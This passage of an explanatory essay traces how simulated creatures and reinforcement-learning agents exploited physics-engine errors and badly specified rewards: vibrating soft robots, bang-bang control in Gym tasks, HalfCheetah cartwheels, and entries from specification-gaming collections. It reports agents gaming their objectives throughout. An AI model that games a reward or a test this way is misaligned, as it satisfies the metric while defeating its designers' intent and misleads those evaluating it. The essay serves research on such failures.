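ODE had two friction models, both approximate. In one, the maximum friction force depended on the load, as in Coulomb friction. The other took less computation and gave each contact a fixed maximum whatever the load, so a foot that barely touched the ground could grip as hard as one carrying the whole body. Wiley doesn't say which model Breve used, but the effect of the heavy head suggests it was the one that depended on load. Neither Miconi and Channon nor Chaumont and colleagues name their friction model.

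Wiley also varied the friction coefficient of the floor from about 0.0002 to 12.8 and was surprised that the final distance hardly changed, except at very high friction. Under Coulomb friction and Earth gravity, a floor with a coefficient of 0.0002 can accelerate a dog's centre of mass by only 0.002 m/s². That allows about 10 cm of travel in a ten-second trial, however the dog moves its legs. Perhaps the setting did not take full effect, for instance because Breve combined the floor's friction with a separate value for the feet. If it did, the dogs had more grip than Coulomb friction allows, and their gaits depended on a simulator error. Wiley did not investigate the result or report the timestep.

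### One engine, many users

Sims could rewrite his physics code when he found an error, and the error affected only his own creatures. Taylor and Massey could only screen out the creatures that triggered errors in MathEngine, whose solver other groups also used. Taylor and Massey found that Havok, a competing engine, also became unstable in some situations, and concluded that any evolutionary experiment of this kind would probably need stability checks.

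*Evolving virtual creatures revisited* (2007) describes another reconstruction of Sims's creatures that used ODE. The robot simulator Gazebo also used it, and the example in Player/Stage's *ODE Physics Engine*, part of Gazebo's documentation, sets ERP to 0.2, ODE's default. The jitter described in the Open Dynamics Engine FAQ and on a Gazebo help forum is instability, not a way of moving. The FAQ includes a question that begins "My simulation jitters and/or explodes". In the forum post, *Prevent robot going through obstacle showing unstable behaviour*, a user who was training a robot to avoid obstacles reports that it jittered and its joints drifted apart after collisions, and that adjusting ERP, friction and damping had not helped.

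Researchers who used the same engine could also share fixes. Miconi published the stable settings for other ODE users, and Taylor and Massey found that a later version of MathEngine was much more stable. *Extending Open Dynamics Engine for the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* describes how developers made ODE's solver more stable for a US defence agency's robot contest by adding damping to the joints of a simulated humanoid.

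If two groups evolve the same odd gait on the same engine, the second result is weak evidence that the gait would work in reality, because both results may depend on the same error in the engine. Chaumont and colleagues could have tested for this, because their software let them replace ODE with either of two other engines. They wanted this option for upgrades and for moving to other operating systems, and they don't report using it to check whether a gait still worked on another engine.

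## Soft robots that vibrated across the floor, 2013

The simulator used for the soft robots of 2013 calculated its timestep from the robot's body, so evolution could make the physics less accurate by changing the body. In the experiments on MathEngine and ODE, researchers chose a single timestep for all creatures.

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved the robots for *Unshackling Evolution* to find out whether soft materials would produce more complex and natural bodies than the rigid blocks that Sims and most later researchers had used.

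### Bodies without controllers

Each robot was built from cubes called voxels, normally within a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. Each position in the grid could be empty or hold a voxel made of one of four materials. Two materials were muscles that swelled and shrank by 20% at a preset frequency, in opposite phase. The other two were passive, one soft and one stiff.

Only the robots' bodies evolved. A small network of mathematical functions took a cell's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the material to put there. The functions included sines and bell curves, so neighbouring cells tended to get the same material and the robots developed large patches of muscle that worked together. The robots had no policy or sensors, and they couldn't speed up their muscles.

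Cheney and colleagues ran each version of the experiment 35 times, with a population of 30 robots over 1,000 generations, or about a million trials per version. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved in 10 muscle cycles. In three versions, they also penalized robots for their number of cells, muscle cells, or connections between cells. The penalty for cells multiplied the distance by 1 − n/1000, where n is the number of cells, so a 400-cell robot kept 60% of its distance and a 10-cell robot would have kept 99%.

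### How the exploit worked

Cheney and the other three authors of the 2013 study are all co-authors of the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues, which describes the exploit. It worked as follows:

1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a timestep each robot could tolerate. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter timesteps.
2. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, so they got a long timestep.
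3. During a long timestep, the bottom cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected the contact.
4. The simulator then pushed the cells back out. This push supplied energy that the muscles had not.
5. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

A strip of frames in the collection shows some of these robots moving left to right. Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of cells, the timestep, the speed or the frequency of the vibration, and they don't say how anyone noticed the problem. Because the muscles ran at a preset frequency, any faster shaking must have come from the body's springiness and its contact with the floor.

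The simulator gave small robots long timesteps, which made their physics the least accurate but saved very little computing time. The work in each timestep is roughly proportional to the number of cells, so each timestep for a 10-cell robot takes about a hundredth of the computation needed for a 1,000-cell robot.

### VoxCAD's rules for time and the floor

Cheney and colleagues used VoxCAD, a simulator that Hiller and Lipson (2012) described in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. VoxCAD treats each cell as a point with mass and rotational inertia, and connects neighbouring cells with springy beams called bonds. It moves the cells using the semi-implicit Euler method. Drewello (2013) asked in *Specifics on Source Code for Voxelyze* how the engine inside VoxCAD worked, and the developer answered "(smart) Euler integration". Hiller and Lipson preferred semi-implicit Euler to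 a Runge-Kutta method because they thought Runge-Kutta's predictions were unsuited to so many cells and to friction that alternately sticks and slips.

In their limit on the timestep, h < 1/(2πω), ω is the highest natural frequency of any bond. They calculate it as √(k/m), where k is the bond's stiffness and m is the mass of the lighter of the two cells it connects. For cubes of side L, made of one material with elastic modulus E and density ρ, their formulas give k = E·L, and the mass is ρ·L³. The limit then becomes

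h < (L/2π)·√(ρ/E)

The number of cells does not appear in this formula, so a 10-cell robot and a 1,000-cell robot built from the same cells would get the same timestep.

User notes for VoxCAD list a 2019 project's settings as a modulus of 10 MPa, a density of a million kilograms per cubic metre and a muscle cycle of 0.2 s. The writer of the notes had never seen such a dense material but found it worked in simulation. If the cells were 1 cm across, the timestep limit would be 0.5 ms, which gives 400 timesteps per muscle cycle.

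VoxCAD's floor is only as stiff as the cell touching it, so in a robot made of one material, a floor contact has about the same natural frequency ω as a bond. The contact lasts half an oscillation, π/ω, which is about 20 timesteps at the published limit. That is enough to calculate the bounce well, as in the earlier example with a 0.5 ms timestep.

The published rules don't explain the exploit, at least in a robot made of one material. The timestep they allow is no longer for small robots than for large ones, and it is too short for cells to sink far before the simulator responds.

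### What could link cell count to the timestep

Cell size is one link between the number of cells and the limit on the timestep. Dividing a robot of fixed size into cells half as wide gives it eight times as many cells and halves the limit. Cheney and colleagues evolved robots on grids of 5, 10 and 20 cells per side. But when a robot loses cells during evolution, its remaining cells don't get larger, so this link can't have given small bodies an advantage within a run.

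A second possibility is that the simulator estimated the stability of the whole body. Larger bodies are somewhat less stable. For a straight chain of N identical cells free to move along its length, the highest natural frequency is 2ω·cos(π/2N), which is 1.41ω for two cells and approaches 2ω for a long chain. A simulator that used this frequency would give shorter timesteps to robots with more cells, as Lehman and colleagues describe. But for chains, the timesteps would differ by at most a factor of 1.41, and the small robot's longer timestep would suit its lower frequency.

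Mixed materials may be a better explanation. Hiller and Lipson base their timestep limit on the bonds but not the floor. They calculate the stiffness of a bond between two materials as 2E₁E₂/(E₁ + E₂), so a bond between a very stiff cell and a soft one is less than twice as stiff as a bond between two soft cells. The floor contact under the stiff cell, however, has the cell's full stiffness. The table assumes that the stiff material is 100 times stiffer than the soft one and that all cells have the same mass. Its last column compares the timestep with the one the same rule would give for the floor contact.

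| Cells in the robot | Stiffest bond (soft = 1) | Timestep (soft = 1) | Timestep ÷ limit for the floor contact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft cells only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Soft cells and one stiff cell, which touches the floor | 1.98 | 0.71 | 7.1 |
| Soft cells and two adjoining stiff cells, which touch the floor | 100 | 0.10 | 1 |

When the robot has a single stiff foot, the simulator's timestep is seven times too long for the foot's contact with the floor, which lasts less than three timesteps. Without damping or the pull of the bonds, a stiff cell that started a timestep exactly at the surface would bounce off with 44% more energy than it had on arrival.

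Small robots would be more likely to have this problem. In a large robot, the stiff cells usually form a patch, and the simulator shortens the timestep when at least two of them touch. A robot of a few cells can easily have a lone stiff cell. This is only a calculation from the published formulas. Cheney and colleagues don't report how much stiffer their stiff material was, and Lehman and colleagues attribute the longer timestep to the number of cells, not to the materials.

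The explanation may be a rule in the code that nobody described in print. Researchers often modified VoxCAD's engine for their own projects. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017), which Cheney co-wrote, presents a software package that includes several versions of the engine because merging them would have been complicated. The paper doesn't mention a rule based on cell count either. For now, the 2018 account is the only evidence for the link between cell count and timestep.

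### From shaking to drifting

VoxCAD's friction rules can turn a robot's shaking into travel when the timestep is too long.

A yes/no flag keeps each cell on the floor from sliding until the sideways force exceeds the limit for static friction. The cell then slides against a friction force of μ_d·N, where N is the load on the cell and μ_d is the coefficient for sliding. VoxCAD stops a sliding cell when its speed v satisfies

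v ≤ μ_d·N·h/m

The right-hand side is the most speed that friction could remove in one timestep. Without this rule, friction could reverse a slow cell's motion instead of stopping it, as drag can in simulated water.

The rule works well if N, the load on a cell, is about right. But N depends on how deep the cell is in the floor, so a cell that has sunk too far also experiences too much friction. In the earlier worked example, a 1 g body sank until the floor pushed back with 0.25 N for a whole 5 ms timestep. If μ_d is 0.5, VoxCAD would stop such a cell in one timestep from any sideways speed up to 0.625 m/s. With a 0.5 ms timestep, the greatest load is about 0.16 N and friction removes at most 0.04 m/s per timestep.

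A long timestep thus makes a cell alternate between stopping abruptly on the floor and moving freely above it, which could make a lopsided robot drift in one direction. Lehman and colleagues explain where the energy came from but not what set the direction, so the role of friction here is an inference from VoxCAD's rules.

### Three repairs

Lehman and colleagues list three changes, each of which breaks the chain at a different point.

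Raising the minimum body size stopped evolution from producing the smallest robots, which got the longest timesteps, but it didn't correct the physics. A robot at the new minimum size would still have had a longer timestep than a bigger one, though perhaps not long enough to be worth exploiting.

**A revised timestep calculation** reduced how far cells sank into the ground. It is the only one of the three changes that addressed the cause, which was that long timesteps let cells sink deeply. Lehman and colleagues don't give the new formula.

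With more damping at ground contact, cells could still sink too far and get pushed out, but the damping removed energy from the bounce. Enough damping would keep that energy from building up into a sustained vibration.

Damping probably would not have been reliable without one of the other changes. Hiller and Lipson let users set a damping ratio ζ for collisions, from 0 for no damping to 1 for critical damping, which is just enough to stop a spring from oscillating. In each timestep, damping reduces a cell's velocity by a fraction 2ζωh, where ω is the spring's natural frequency and h is the length of the timestep. With ζ = 1 and the timestep at its published limit, the fraction is 0.32, so the cell slows down smoothly. With a timestep ten times longer, the fraction is 3.2, so the cell reverses direction at more than twice its original speed. The damping then adds energy, like the drag on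 a thin panel in Sims's simulated water.

Damping also weakens bounces that real physics would allow, so too much of it would penalise robots that travel by jumping. Lehman and colleagues don't report testing the changes separately, so it isn't clear whether the new timestep calculation would have been enough on its own.

Later soft-robot simulators handle timestep and damping in different ways. The manual for gpuVoxels, a successor to VoxCAD, lists the timestep fraction and the damping of bonds and collisions as separate settings. The VoxCAD user notes suggest raising the "ground damping ratio" if a robot looks too energetic, so users have to judge this by eye. *Evolution Gym* runs 1,500 timesteps per simulated second, 30 for each command, so a robot can't lengthen its timestep by losing cells.

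### The gait called "Jitter"

Cheney and colleagues sorted their evolved robots into types by how they moved, and called one type "Jitter" or "Bouncer". Its description differs from that of the vibration exploit, though the two are easy to confuse. A Jitter robot has a long body, often made mostly of one muscle material, and pushes itself forward by bouncing its often large back section up and down. The vibrating robots had only a few cells and got their energy from the floor.

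In the comparison of penalties, Jitter appeared only in runs that penalised cells, muscle or connections. This is weak evidence of a link between Jitter and the exploit, which required small bodies. Penalties can favour smaller bodies, but they also changed which materials the robots used, and two other gaits, an upright jump and a flapping motion, were also missing from the runs without penalties.

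A separate comparison weakens the connection further. When Cheney and colleagues allowed only one material, muscle, and apparently imposed no penalty, the robots could do little except jump or bounce, because all their cells swelled and shrank together. Bouncing therefore seems to depend at least partly on simple materials, which fits the description of Jitter robots as mostly one muscle.

A real soft body that bounced its rear end could also move by shifting its load, so Jitter is probably a vibration gait that real physics allows, or a bouncing gait if the muscles were slow. But nobody has reported rerunning it with a shorter timestep, and Cheney and colleagues didn't build a Jitter robot, so some of its speed could still have come from how the simulator modeled the floor.

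### What the researchers published at the time

In their 2013 paper, Cheney and colleagues don't mention the exploit or give the timestep, a minimum body size or the contact damping. Their description of the method therefore doesn't show whether they had made the repairs before the final runs. They probably had, because Lehman and colleagues say the changes were meant to produce more realistic results, and none of the published gaits involve a few cells skittering across the floor.

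The next description of the simulator, a 2014 journal article by Hiller and Lipson, also didn't mention that robots had exploited a version of it. The article gave the same timestep, floor and friction rules, and cited the work by Cheney and colleagues as a successful use of VoxCAD.

A student project, Segert's *Crawling Before Walking*, offers some indirect evidence about the code that Cheney and colleagues released. Segert reran the experiment for 500 generations with modified versions of that code, including runs with a penalty for cells. A vibrating robot of a few cells would have kept nearly its whole score in the penalized runs. Yet with the original type of network, the best robots were roughly spherical, with a large mass of muscle and a smaller stiff section at the back. This suggests that the released code included the repairs, but Segert did only two runs without a penalty and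 apparently one with each penalty, too few to rule out the exploit.

Cheney and colleagues archived their source code, parameter settings and all their evolved robots in the Dryad Digital Repository. The code should show how the simulator set its timestep, and anyone who can still run the code could test the Jitter robots with a shorter timestep. The archive may not contain the vibrating robots themselves if they evolved only in runs that the researchers discarded.

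## Vibration in deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, 2016 to 2022

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. The benchmark tasks fix the body, the timestep and the reward in advance, so an agent can exploit the simulator only through its motor commands. The soft robots of 2013, by contrast, could lengthen their own timestep by losing cells.

OpenAI released the best-known set of tasks, Gym, in 2016. Its walkers are simulated in MuJoCo and include Humanoid, the four-legged Ant, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner confined to a vertical plane. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron et al., 2018) described Gym as the de facto benchmark and offered a second set of MuJoCo tasks. PyBullet, the Python interface to the Bullet engine, has its own versions of several Gym walkers.

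Tassa and colleagues quote Sims's warning about energy leaks as "Sims' Law" and blame unstable physics mostly on the timestep. Before releasing their tasks, they ran several learning algorithms on each one and revised it until they judged the physics "stable and non-exploitable". *dm_control* (2020), a later description of the software, repeats this account. Neither paper describes the exploits that the test agents found, so the best cases from this period may have been fixed before release without being documented.

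### Settings that affect shaking

Most benchmarks hold each command for several timesteps, which is called action repeat or frame skip. This limits how fast an agent can command a vibration. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, point out that action repeat was fundamental to early game-playing agents but that many later papers treated it as a minor detail. Most Gym walking environments also subtract a control penalty, w·Σa², from the reward, where a is the command to each motor and w is a fixed weight.

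| Gym task | Timestep | Timesteps per command | Fastest commanded shake | Cost of full commands, per control step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 10 ms | 5 | 10 Hz | 0.6 |
| Ant | 10 ms | 5 | 10 Hz | 4 |
| Humanoid | 3 ms | 5 | 33 Hz | 0.27 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 2 ms | 4 | 62.5 Hz | 0.003 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 2 ms | 4 | 62.5 Hz | 0.006 |

The last column gives the points an agent loses when all its motors run at their limits. A forward speed of 1 m/s earns 1 point per control step, or 1.25 in recent versions of Humanoid. Running all the motors at their limits therefore cancels the reward for 3 mm/s of forward speed in Hopper and 4 m/s in Ant. Humanoid's penalty is low partly because its commands only range from −0.4 to 0.4, according to the Gym documentation.

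Joint damping also works against shaking. It resists each joint's motion in proportion to the joint's speed, so a joint that swings through the same angle twice as often loses four times as much energy per second.

By default, MuJoCo's soft contacts behave like critically damped springs with a time constant of 20 ms, and its documentation recommends a time constant of at least two timesteps. HalfCheetah's 10 ms timestep is right at that limit. These contacts shouldn't bounce much, which may be one reason there are fewer reports of walkers gaining free energy in MuJoCo than in the older penalty-contact simulators.

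### What users reported

There is no well-sourced report of a trained benchmark walker climbing by vibration. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of agents that satisfied their objective as written but not as intended, has no such entry. Its closest entry on climbing describes video-game robots that evolved a wiggle to get over walls. The list also includes a Box2D walker, which slid along by hooking one leg through the other.

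The list includes a four-legged robot that wiggled across the floor. Its task was to carry a ball on its back, and it exploited the scoring by dropping the ball into a leg joint, where the ball couldn't fall off. The entry gives no timestep or frequency, and nothing in it implies that the wiggle depended on a physics error. A soccer robot on the list vibrated against the ball because each touch earned reward, but the vibration didn't move the robot anywhere.

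Robohub's *Towards a virtual stuntman* (2018) lists "jittering, asymmetric gaits" among the usual faults of characters trained with deep reinforcement learning. It describes the motion as unnatural but does not state whether the jitter moved the characters forward.

The reward causes some rapid stepping. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes legged robots trained to match a commanded speed. They tend to take many small steps because these keep the body's speed steady, and researchers had to add rewards for lifting the feet to get longer strides. When the robot was rewarded for reaching a target instead, it took larger, smoother steps without those added rewards.

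The clearest first-hand reports of broken physics come from PyBullet users whose agents learned to fly or stay in the air. In about 2021, the user tingxfan reported in the forum thread *[Interesting finding] The humanoid can fly in Pybullet* that a humanoid had learned to fly. Its training included a curiosity reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so it could have been rewarded just for triggering a physics error. Another user had trained a quadruped to jump and found that it used its motors to stay in the air. Erwin Coumans, Bullet's main developer, suggested that the motors were too strong, the timestep was too long or the joints were hitting their limits, and recommended lower torques and a shorter timestep. Nobody reported whether that worked. Nobody mentioned shaking or gave a timestep either, so these look like simulator exploits but not vibration gaits.

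A simulated body can fly away even when no learning is involved. In *What parameters to tune to stabilize collisions* (2019), JJJK described a PyBullet humanoid that received random commands and, after a while, flew away. Changing the timestep, the number of solver iterations and the contact correction seemed only to delay this. Switching to another model of the same robot stopped it. The first model had collision shapes covering whole limbs, while the second had small spheres near the joints. Another user noticed that only the second had joint limits, so either difference could be the cause.

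JJJK had set β, the contact correction factor in Baumgarte stabilisation, to 0.9, believing that PyBullet's own walkers used this value. At this setting, a body that sinks into the floor for one timestep can come out at up to 90% of its original speed, compared with 20% at ODE's default setting. The bounce alone adds no energy, unlike the stamping trick described earlier.

### Why extreme commands pay

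Trained policies often jump between the largest and smallest commands available, which engineers call bang-bang control. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues explain this with a control theory result from the 1950s.

Suppose that a command a, between −1 and 1, affects the motion in proportion to its size:

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)·a

Here s is the state of the body, meaning its positions and velocities. The agent maximises the total of r(s) − c(a), the reward for the state minus the cost of the command. According to Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best command at any moment is the one that maximises

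k·a − c(a), where k = p·g(s).

The quantity p measures how much a small change in the state changes future reward, so k measures how much pushing in the positive direction changes it. If the reward does not penalize commands, the best command maximizes k·a, a straight line whose highest point is at one end. The best command is +1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative, even if k is tiny.

With a cost of |a|, the agent does nothing unless |k| is greater than 1, in which case it gives a full command. With a squared cost of w·a², the best command is k/(2w), limited to between −1 and 1. The next table applies these rules to a weight of 1, which Seyde and colleagues analyse, and to the smaller weights that Gym uses for Hopper and HalfCheetah.

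| Value of pushing, k | No cost | 0.001·a² (Hopper) | 0.1·a² (HalfCheetah) | 1·a² | Cost of \|a\| |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small penalty therefore has almost the same effect as no penalty. A Hopper agent should use full commands whenever k exceeds 0.002. This argument does not depend on contact, friction or the timestep, so an agent in a perfect simulator would do the same.

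An agent can use extreme commands without shaking, for instance by pushing fully forward for half a stride and fully back for the other half. Fast switching becomes likely when the movement needs little or no force, such as when holding a limb still, but the agent can only choose +1 or −1. In theory, the agent may have to switch infinitely often, which is known as chattering, but a simulator allows at most one switch per control step.

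Repeating commands makes that shake slower but much larger. If a full command accelerates a joint at α and the agent reverses the command at every control step of length T, the joint swings through an angle of αT²/4. With α = 100 rad/s² and T = 10 ms, that is 0.14 degrees, which is too small to notice. At HalfCheetah's control step of 50 ms, the joint swings back and forth through 3.6 degrees ten times a second.

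Commenters on the blog post *Jitters No Evidence of Stupidity in RL* discussed two other reasons for jitter: the agents often have no resting move that would save energy, and violent movement can't injure them.

### Agents with only two commands

Seyde and colleagues also tested how much performance an agent loses when it can only push at full strength. They used four learning algorithms and eight Control Suite tasks, including Cheetah Run, Walker Walk, Quadruped Run and Humanoid Walk. The usual policy draws each command from a bell curve over the whole range. Their altered version chose only between the maximum and the minimum for each motor. They ran each experiment with four random seeds.

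The two-command agents scored about as well as ordinary ones on most tasks. Exceptions included Finger Spin with one algorithm that learned from images, and the cart-pole tasks with another. Seyde and colleagues counted the commands that ordinary trained policies gave over 1,000 steps and found many at the extremes, particularly on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. They then trained two-command students to copy ordinary teachers. The students did well on every task tested except Humanoid, so the teachers' intermediate commands apparently contributed little.

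Six of the eight tasks had no action cost. The other two, Cartpole Swingup and Humanoid Walk, had one and so help test the theory. On Cartpole Swingup, the ordinary policy used extreme commands to swing the pole up and commands near zero to balance it, much as the theory predicts. Humanoid Walk matched the theory less closely. Some joints still received extreme commands, and these joints differed between training runs. A fixed action cost discourages bang-bang control, but training can still produce it.

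In another experiment, Seyde and colleagues added two penalties to the Walker and Quadruped tasks, one for large commands and one for changes between successive commands. The commands became smaller and smoother, but Quadruped's score on the original reward fell, and the gaits were only slightly more robust to sensor faults and delays. A large penalty can also keep an agent from learning the task. On versions of the cart-pole and walker tasks that gave reward only for good performance, ordinary agents with an action penalty learned to save effort and scored zero. Benchmark designers therefore have a reason to keep penalties small, even though small penalties encourage extreme commands.

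Low penalties on commands seem to explain most of the bang-bang control and idle jitter in these benchmarks, but they can't explain how shaking would move a body forward. Seyde and colleagues don't report any agent that moved this way, though they warn that maximising reward may exploit peculiarities of the simulation.

### HalfCheetah's cartwheels

The best-documented breakdown of a benchmark simulator in this period involved spinning. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Rajan and colleagues automated the choice of settings for PETS, an algorithm that learns to predict how the body will move and uses those predictions to plan its commands. The settings included its learning rate and how far ahead it planned. They trained PETS on HalfCheetah for 300 trials of 1,000 control steps each, with forward speed as the reward.

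Most successful agents ran, but some stumbled, turned the stumble into a cartwheel and kept rolling. The five best agents from one tuning method averaged about 50,000 points, while many that ran upright scored about 10,000. At one point per metre per second, those scores correspond to average speeds of about 50 and 10 m/s.

Some agents then rolled so fast that MuJoCo's numbers overflowed (became too large for the computer to store). *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a blog post about the same work, includes an example of the resulting warning, which reports an infinite or huge acceleration after 40.42 simulated seconds. With a control step of 50 ms, that is about four-fifths of the way through a trial.

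One tuning method returned agents to earlier checkpoints when their scores dropped. When it tuned the planner's settings, the agents reliably learned to run fast but never learned to roll, because going back to a checkpoint undid the stumbles that led to rolling.

The overflow is a solver failure, but the cartwheel isn't a vibration gait, because the body turned continuously in one direction instead of oscillating. It is less clear how much of its speed was physically realistic. Zhang and colleagues describe a bug that lets the forward speed grow to infinity, while Lambert and colleagues describe a body that gained speed by chaining cartwheels until the simulator could no longer handle the motion. A real machine with strong enough motors could also cartwheel, at least at moderate speeds.

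The physics is doubtful at 50 m/s. If the body rolled like a wheel with a radius of half a metre, it would turn 57 degrees in every 10 ms timestep, or a full turn about every six timesteps. A leg could hit the floor and leave it between two collision checks. Errors that large could have added energy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report repeating the run with a shorter timestep.

Other researchers had already limited this behaviour. The Control Suite's Cheetah earns no extra reward above 10 m/s, so rolling at 50 m/s would earn no more than running at 10. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports that HalfCheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up. In its experiments, the reward was changed to give more weight to the body's tilt, and the motors were cut off once the tilt passed 90 degrees. Both changes make the exploit less rewarding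 without altering the physics.

### Changing the timestep under a fixed policy

None of these studies reports rerunning a trained walker with a shorter timestep and the same control rate, or running one policy unchanged in both MuJoCo and Bullet.

In the closest experiment to a test for physics errors, Seyde and colleagues ran trained policies at a tenth of the normal control rate on Cartpole, a fifth on Walker and a quarter on Quadruped. Under this change and several sensor disturbances, two-command and ordinary policies kept similar shares of their normal scores, so the two-command policies evidently didn't depend much more on fast switching. But a lower control rate also makes a policy react later, so a drop in score wouldn't show that the policy had relied on a physics error.

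*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which Lambert co-wrote, used MuJoCo 1.50.1 and notes that the simulator version made a significant difference when replicating papers in the field. It doesn't say how large the difference was or what caused it. Possible causes include a change in contact physics or in what the agent observes.

### Later versions

The Farama Foundation now maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, which has eleven MuJoCo tasks. To reproduce old results, users have to install the old versions' dependencies separately. Version 5 of the tasks lets users choose the number of timesteps per command. It also corrected Walker2d, whose right foot had less than half the friction coefficient of its left, so some lopsided gaits in older papers may have been adaptations to the unequal friction.

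The Control Suite is still in use. *V-Simba* (2026) tests an algorithm on 18 of its tasks and lists the action repeat for each environment, from which readers can work out how fast an agent could have shaken.

Newer projects emphasize physical robots more. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) provides simulated tasks, and its developers have transferred policies trained on them to real robots, including the Unitree Go1 quadruped and the Unitree G1 humanoid. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues built a physical version of Gymnasium's Ant that learns to walk from scratch in about an hour, using only its own experience. If this robot learned to creep by shaking, a simulator error could not be the cause.

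## How the cases were collected and retold, 2018 to 2020

For more than two decades, most of these stories spread only by word of mouth. Lehman and colleagues say this is because an exploit usually interrupts the experiment someone meant to run, surprise is too subjective for a scientific paper, and papers by convention describe only the final successful runs. The 2013 paper on soft robots, which leaves out the vibrating ones, fits this pattern.

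### The collection of anecdotes

The 2018 collection began with a call for stories sent to mailing lists on digital evolution, the study of evolution inside computers. More than 90 stories came in, and the first version included 27 of them, covering the work of over 50 researchers. The journal *Artificial Life* published the collection in 2020.

Lehman and colleagues describe the accounts as first-hand and fact-checked. The contributors are co-authors, which strongly supports the first claim, but the paper doesn't explain how anyone checked the facts. Some stories include links to video. The three about shaking have less visual evidence. The one about soft robots has a strip of frames, and the other two have no pictures.

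Two of these stories are about Sims's swimmers and the soft robots. The third is about NERO, a 2005 video game in which robot soldiers evolve while people play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots instead "consistently" evolved a wiggle that let them walk up the walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, and report that the robots walked around walls after the team closed the loophole. They don't describe the bug. Perhaps Torque pushed a robot that overlapped a wall upwards as well as outwards, which would let it climb by wiggling, but this is a guess. The case is clearly a simulator exploit, and it is also a vibration gait if the wiggle was small and fast.

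The collection can't show how common such exploits are, because its organisers asked for surprising stories and kept the best. They call it a "greatest hits" collection and suggest a survey to measure how often researchers are surprised.

### Krakovna's list

In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, announced a public list in the post *Specification gaming examples in AI*. Krakovna wanted clear hacks that satisfied an objective as written but not its purpose, rather than solutions that were merely poor. The list began with about 30 examples, many of them from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, and Krakovna invited readers to submit more.

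Krakovna put the examples into a common format, shortened some of the summaries and decided whether each example fitted the definition. This took about ten hours for the first 50 or so, which left little time to trace stories to their origins. An entry is therefore no more reliable than its source, and the shortening sometimes made it less reliable.

One copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, though later versions may have more. The newest example in that copy is HalfCheetah's cartwheels, from 2021. Krakovna's page about the list was still online in March 2026, when the reference site Longterm Wiki saved a copy. Forum posts still linked to the 2018 announcement in July 2026.

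Fourteen of the list's 62 entries, including "twitching", "floor collisions" and "walking up walls", came from Lehman and colleagues, so the two collections count as a single report of each of those cases.

### A walker that slid on folded legs

The "self-intersection" entry comes from *AI Learns To Walk* (2019), a video by the YouTube programmer Code Bullet. The walkers were simulated in Box2D, a two-dimensional physics engine for games. According to the list, they clipped one leg into the other and slid along the ground "with phantom forces". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay on DeepMind's website, shows a humanoid robot made of blocks. Its legs fold into a W underneath it, and it slides across the screen on its side.

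The robot needs a push from the ground to slide, because a force between its legs isn't enough. When a solver separates two overlapping legs, it should push them equally hard in opposite directions, which leaves the robot's centre of mass where it was.

The Baumgarte correction described earlier could make a robot slide. Suppose two 0.5 kg legs overlap by 10 mm, and the solver removes a fifth of the overlap in each timestep of 1/60 s. The solver then separates the legs at 0.12 m/s. In mid-air, each leg would move at 0.06 m/s in opposite directions, and the robot as a whole would not move. If one leg grips the ground, the other moves forward at the full 0.12 m/s, and the ground gives the robot 0.06 N·s of forward momentum. The motors then pull the legs back into overlap. If the gripping leg carries less weight by then, it slides forward to join the other leg, and the robot has moved forward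 slightly. Repeated many times a second, these tiny steps would look like a smooth slide.

This is a reconstruction, and Box2D may have corrected the overlap in a different way. Neither account of the walker mentions shaking, so on present evidence the case is a simulator exploit but not a vibration gait. Neither account mentions a repair. Programmers can switch off contact between chosen bodies in Box2D, which would remove the push but also let the legs pass through each other.

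### The Minitaur and its ball

PyBullet includes a model of the Minitaur, a real four-legged robot. Erwin Coumans had tried putting a duck on the simulated robot's back and ending the trial if the duck fell, hoping that a harder task would produce policies that also worked on the real robot. Ha repeated this experiment in *Evolving Stable Strategies* (2017). The duck had a flat bottom, and even a policy trained without it could sometimes carry it, so Ha replaced it with a ball.

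Ha used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts its random changes towards directions that worked before. The algorithm found a policy in which the robot let the ball slide into a hole made for the robot's legs and then carried the ball there. Ha attributed this to design flaws in the environment.

The contact physics seems to have worked properly. A solid ball rolled into a gap, and the sides of the gap held it. A shorter timestep would probably not have stopped the trick, and a real Minitaur with a similar gap might manage it too. The mistake was to assume that if the ball hadn't fallen off, the robot was balancing it.

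Ha then made the ball smaller, and CMA-ES found a policy that walked while balancing it. The same policy could also carry the duck. The hole was still there, and Ha doesn't explain why a smaller ball helped. Perhaps it dropped through the hole and ended the trial.

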